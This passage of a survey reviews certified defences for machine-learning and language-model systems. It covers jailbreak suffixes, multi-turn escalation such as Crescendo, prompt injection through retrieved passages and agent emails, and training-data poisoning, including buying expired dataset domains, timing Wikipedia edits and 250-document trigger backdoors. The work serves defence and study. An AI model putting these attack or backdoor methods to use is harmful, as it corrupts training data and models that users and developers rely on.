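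Suppose the filter recognizes a request as harmful, and an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whatever the suffix contains. A majority vote over the same versions could not guarantee this for suffixes longer than d/2. Erase-and-check can do better because it only has to protect against harmful prompts passing as safe.

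The system is certain to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches before any attack. That share was 92% on 520 test prompts with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with a small classifier trained for the task. These figures can be measured without running an attack, but they apply only to the test prompts, and the filter may do worse on other kinds of harmful request.

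The number of checks depends on where the attacker may insert tokens:

| Where the attacker may insert up to d tokens | Checks for a prompt of n tokens | Largest d tested with the small classifier | Seconds per safe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d + 1 | 30 | – |
| In one block anywhere | About n × d | 30 | 0.30 |
| At scattered positions | About nᵈ | 6 | 28.11 |

The safe prompts in these tests averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens removed, while a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion.

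More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one version in 1,000 at random, a safe prompt that needed 800 checks would have a 55% chance of rejection. With Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system still accepted 97% of safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by training the small classifier on shortened versions of safe prompts.

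The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that replace words instead of adding them, because erasing tokens doesn't recover the original request. A paraphrase counts as a new prompt, which the filter may miss.

### Hiding tokens at random

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a certified defense against replaced tokens. They hide a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, record whether it refuses or complies, and take a vote over many selections. They call this certified semantic smoothing, although the guarantee concerns the number of replaced tokens, not their meaning. They fine-tune the model to recognize a harmful request from the remaining tokens.

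The paper describes the certificate as deterministic, but its procedure estimates the vote from 100,000 random selections and a confidence bound, so the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. A larger problem is that the theorem states the wrong condition. It requires the winning answer's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of selections that contain none of the attacker's replaced tokens. The proof gives the correct, stricter threshold of 2(1 − ρ).

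The difference decides whether the method certifies anything at the recommended setting, in which the model sees 70% of the tokens. A single replaced token then appears in 70% of the selections. If the model changes its answer whenever it sees that token, the attacker wins the vote. The stated condition requires a lead of only 0.4 in this case, while the proof's condition requires 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1. The correct condition can hold only if the replaced tokens appear in fewer than half of the selections:

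| Share of tokens the model sees | Accuracy on general-knowledge test | Median certified radius reported | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | 0 |

The figures in the last column are for a unanimous vote before the attack, so real certificates would often be smaller. The radii that Cheng and colleagues report are too large even for the theorem as stated. At 70%, 100,000 unanimous votes would satisfy its condition for at most seven replaced tokens, but they report an average of 14.6 in their main GCG test.

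The measured results do not depend on the theorem, and they are evidence that the defence works against the attacks tested. In the same test, the defence reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%.

The stated threat model also includes inserted and deleted tokens, but the proof compares two prompts position by position. Inserting a token near the beginning shifts every later token, so most of them may count as changed.

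### Whole conversations

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. Crescendo, for example, begins with innocent questions and escalates gradually. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this lower bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on this product. They group conversations into clusters, some of which may be safer than others, and estimate the chance of staying safe within a cluster or when moving between clusters. For the 2024 model GPT-4o, they report a bound of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 for the simple product. For Llama 2, the bound falls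 from 0.36 over five turns to 0.02 over 20.

They also use a property they call safety persistence. In each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. They say this improves the bound from pᵏ to βᵏ when β is larger than p. But β can never be larger than p, because a conversation that stays safe and keeps its distance has also stayed safe. Their estimates for Llama 2, 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, therefore cannot both be correct.

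The bounds in the theorems require the lowest probability of safety over every conversation in a cluster and every permitted message. Liu and colleagues estimate this probability from 100 samples per cluster, which can miss a rare message that causes a failure. They found the clusters by analyzing 500 safe conversations, and they acknowledge that an attack may lead a conversation outside them.

The permitted messages are also very limited. In the main experiments, the attacker can change at most five characters of a reference message in each turn. Crescendo's messages are not small edits of reference messages, so the bound does not cover them. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn Crescendo attacks, well above 0.55, which is consistent with the bound but can't confirm it.

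### Corrupted documents

Certificates have been more successful for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker who can publish a web page may get false information or hidden instructions to the model into one of those passages.

A threat model can limit how many passages an attacker corrupts without limiting what those passages contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea as partition voting to this problem. Its system, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and gets an answer from each, so one corrupted passage can affect only one answer.

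The answers are free text, so the system can't just count votes for a label. One version counts keywords. Suppose it retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain, gets an answer from each, and keeps every keyword that appears in at least three answers. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages. If "Everest" appears in eight answers, an attacker who inserts one passage may displace a good one, leaving "Everest" with seven, and can add "Fuji" only once. The attack can change whether a keyword is kept only if its count is close to the threshold, so the defender has a limited number of possible final prompts to examine. A second version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token.

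On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. An ordinary RAG system scored 69% and had no certified accuracy. Most of the experiments allow one corrupted passage among ten. The method depends on several good passages containing the answer, because if only one does, an attacker who controls one passage can give a wrong answer equal support.

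*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later system, provides a weaker kind of guarantee. It converts passages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It considers every subset of passages of a fixed size and finds the smallest ball, centred on one subset, that contains more than half of the subsets. It then passes a weighted average of the central subset's embeddings to the model.

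Their theorem limits how far corrupted passages can move the centre. It requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, and whether they are depends heavily on subset size. With ten passages, two of them corrupted, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 triples are. The theorem doesn't establish that the answer stays correct. Two sentences that differ only in the name of a mountain can have very similar embeddings, so a small movement may change the answer. In tests against particular attacks with 20% of the passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues measured 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on one dataset, but these figures are not certified.

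### The judge and the wording

The guarantees for language models differ in what they cover, what they assume and who decides whether an attack succeeded:

| Method | Edits covered | Basis of the assumption | Judge | Paraphrase covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A suffix that fails after k changes | Assumed, with support from tests | Any yes-or-no test of the response | No |
| 2025 revision | A suffix that usually fails after k changes | Measured on two models | Any yes-or-no test of the response | Tested with PAIR, not proved |
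| Erase-and-check | Up to d inserted tokens | Proved, given the filter's measured accuracy | A filter that reads the prompt | No |
| Certified semantic smoothing | Replaced tokens | Sampled vote, but an incorrect condition | A safety classifier and text matching | No |
| Multi-turn bounds | Five character edits per message | Sampled | Refusal phrases and a keyword list | No |
| RobustRAG | Any content in a few passages | Proved | A reference answer, or a model for long texts | Yes, inside corrupted passages |

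A certificate can be no more reliable than the judge that labels the model's responses. If the judge labels harmful text harmless, the guarantee still counts as met. Judges also label harmless text harmful. Robey and colleagues found that when they changed too many characters in the prompt, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several standard judges labelled that reply a jailbreak.

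Paraphrase is the larger gap. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreak methods, of which 23 rewrite the prompt as a whole and only eight work purely by manipulating tokens. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 uncertified defences, and adaptive attackers who could change more than a few characters or tokens defeated most of them.

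*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence that seems better suited to such attacks. It rewrites each prompt in several ways that preserve its meaning and combines the results. The evidence for it is experimental. A smoothing proof would require knowing how much the random rewrites of one prompt overlap with those of another. This overlap has a known formula for Gaussian noise or hidden tokens, but not for paraphrases written by a language model.

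For agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending email, a system's design can provide a guarantee that holds however an attack is worded. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted text enters the system. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break a stated policy. A malicious email therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still supply a false fact, such as the wrong time for a meeting, which the agent then enters in the user's calendar.

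## Evidence from practice: real attackers, training pipelines and certified uses

Most evasion certificates protect against small, carefully calculated changes to an input, and there is little evidence that real attackers make such changes. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest the attackers had used decades-old tricks. A certificate around a known phishing page would not cover pages like these,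 because they are not slight modifications of it.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many test queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer, so a certificate for one model covers only part of the defense.

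Small changes can work against a deployed system, however. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes in each malicious file. Google then deployed a defence against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Both changes are well below the 128 bytes for which RS-Del certified malware detectors, so in this case a certified threat model is close to a practical attack.

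More recent reviews still find that attackers prefer easier methods. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, name phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, and report that nobody has yet made large-scale use of attacks optimized against a model. The studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. The preference depends on the difficulty of each method, and language models are making defences easier to break. Attackers increasingly target language-model agents, for example by hiding instructions in the documents an agent reads. Norm balls and small limits on the number of edited tokens don't describe such attacks.

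### What practitioners report

Companies rarely publish details of attacks, so researchers have asked the people who build these systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of the 24 who said someone had circumvented their AI systems, only five described evasion or poisoning. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In one of the two poisoning cases, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A certificate against changed labels would suit this attack well if it covered as many examples as the saboteurs handled.

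In a larger survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked what outsiders could reach. The shares below are of all respondents, including those who skipped some questions:

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of respondents who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
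| Evasion without seeing the model | The inputs | 34.6% |
| Direct poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Direct backdoor | The training data and the inputs | 4.7% |

The poisoning figures understate the exposure because an attacker can also alter public data before a company collects it. Even so, attack researchers have often assumed that attackers can alter more data than is realistic. In most of the poisoning papers in a review that Grosse and colleagues used, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took a share of their training data in that range from public sources. Certificates for changes to 2% or less of the data cover an amount closer to what an outsider could plausibly control.

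Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tune models from third parties. A certificate for their own training data would not cover a backdoor already in the supplied model.

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and three quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. They give a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation is for a random sample. Respondents could report only the access they knew about.

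### What incident records miss

Incident collections have grown, but they are little help in estimating how common these attacks are. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected 32 AI security incidents and traced many of them to neglect of standard security practice. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but the database covers all kinds of harm, not just attacks.

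The largest recent collection has 6,639 labelled records about AI systems, most of them from public databases of software vulnerabilities. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used it to check practitioners' ranking of security risks. They could not estimate what proportion of poisoning cases such records capture, so they ranked poisoning using only the votes of about 29 practitioners, which placed it in the middle group of their top ten.

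A low count of recorded poisoning attacks is weak evidence of safety, because a company may never notice a backdoor or may not trace the strange behaviour to its training data. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the European Union's six-month minimum period for keeping logs may end before anyone recognizes an attack that built up slowly. Published cases can also exaggerate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

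### Altering data on the web

Researchers can measure how easy poisoning would be even if they cannot count the attackers. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and colleagues did this for web-scale datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024). Publishers of large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses, and users download the images later. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that, for $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

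Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the copying program reaches it, and the published copy keeps the edit even if moderators undo it within minutes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison about 6.5% of articles in this way. Copying the articles in a random order would make the edits harder to time. Publishers of image datasets can add a cryptographic fingerprint of each image so that users can detect a replacement, but this check also rejects images that a website has only resized.

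An attacker can also poison training data by posting in public discussions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests this with posts that favour one named entity over another. When these posts made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. About 40% of this effect survived when the researchers fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% survived. These models are all small by current standards.

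### The 250-document experiments

Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

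Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

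The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

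The largest of these models is much smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the results do not establish that the number stays constant at greater scale or for subtler backdoors. A later paper, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), describes experiments on how the share of poisoned text affects models of four sizes. Its scaling results measure performance on clean text, so they concern general damage, not hidden triggers.

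### Counts and shares

If an attacker needs about the same number of documents whatever the size of the dataset, it matters a great deal whether a certificate covers a fixed number of documents or a share of the data. For the model with 13 billion parameters, a certificate for 0.01% of the training tokens would cover 26 million tokens, about 62 times as many as the attack used. With ten times as much training data, it would cover about 620 times as many. A certificate for 100 documents would be too small to cover the attack at any dataset size. A fixed count doesn't become less useful as the dataset grows, but it has to exceed the number of documents the attacker needs. That number may be well below 250, since the failure with 100 documents applies to only one attack.

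Documents may also be the wrong unit to count, since one cheap domain can supply thousands of them. In partition voting, a defender could assign all documents from the same web domain to one model. The certificate would then count domains, which cost money. But Wikipedia would count as one domain, so only one model could train on it.

### Why voting does not carry over to pretraining

Partition voting needs at least 500 models to certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, and with exactly 500, all of them must agree. If the largest model's 260 billion training tokens were divided equally among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters.

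Training 500 such models would take far less computation than training the original. The problem is their quality, because a vote can only choose among answers that the small models can produce. Using full-sized models would not help, because each would have only one token of training text for every 25 parameters. Bagging has a similar problem, since certifying against 250 replaced documents would limit each bag to about 0.28% of the dataset.

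All 500 models would also have to run for every token of an answer, and a certificate for the whole answer would have to hold at each token. The defender would need to prepare each model's training data separately too. Developers usually use information from the whole dataset to remove duplicates and filter out poor text, which could let one poisoned document influence every model.

Methods that follow a single training run need no ensemble, but they are even further from working at this scale. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues has so far handled only small linear models. It also requires a repeatable training run, but large runs spread over thousands of chips often vary slightly even with a fixed seed and data order.

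Developers have trained language models with differential privacy, but the protection against poisoning is weak. Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma (2025) has a privacy parameter ε of 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring a tiny additive term, changing two sequences could multiply the probability of an output by up to e⁴, or about 55. The guarantee would therefore allow an output with a 2% chance to become certain, and it gives no useful protection against 250 poisoned documents.

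### Small networks with written specifications

Proofs work best in practice when a network is small, has few inputs and comes with a written statement of what it must do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original logic fills a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce that table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

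Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not be the preferred instruction when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The property covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds instead of a ball around a test example. It also specifies which answer is wrong, so a proof shows that the network meets a requirement, not just that its answer is stable.

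Even so, such a proof covers only one instruction at a time. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of instructions and on how both aircraft move. An attacker who broadcasts a false position could also make the network respond correctly to an aircraft that isn't there.

The verifier competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe includes another aviation example, networks from Collins Aerospace that use a series of recent sensor readings to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The estimates could help an airline schedule maintenance. One property limits how far a small error in the readings can move the estimate. Another requires that signs of greater wear never lengthen the predicted life. Engineers know how parts wear out, so they can state these requirements precisely, but nobody can write a comparable rule for recognizing a cat.

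Neither kind of network appears to be in certified service. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published the ACAS Xu standard in 2020. It uses the tables, and the networks remain research prototypes. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed using the networks where a verifier has shown that they agree with the tables, and keeping part of the tables for the remaining cases.

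### What official documents ask for

The main official documents treat certificates as one possible kind of evidence and don't require them. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance. They present adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, but warn that these defences reduce accuracy and require more computation, and that formal verification scales poorly.

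Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address "where appropriate", but it does not specify a norm, a radius or a number of poisoned examples. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial because many systems don't give outsiders the access that a particular attack needs. A company might therefore meet the requirement by restricting access to its training data, without proving anything about the model.

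According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed these high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they are postponed to 2 August 2028.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act leaves them to aviation law but requires future aviation rules to take its standards into account. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that the model is stable and robust within them. Formal proofs are one way to show this, and EASA studied them with Collins Aerospace in a 2023 project on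 networks that predict the life of mechanical parts. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more detailed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.
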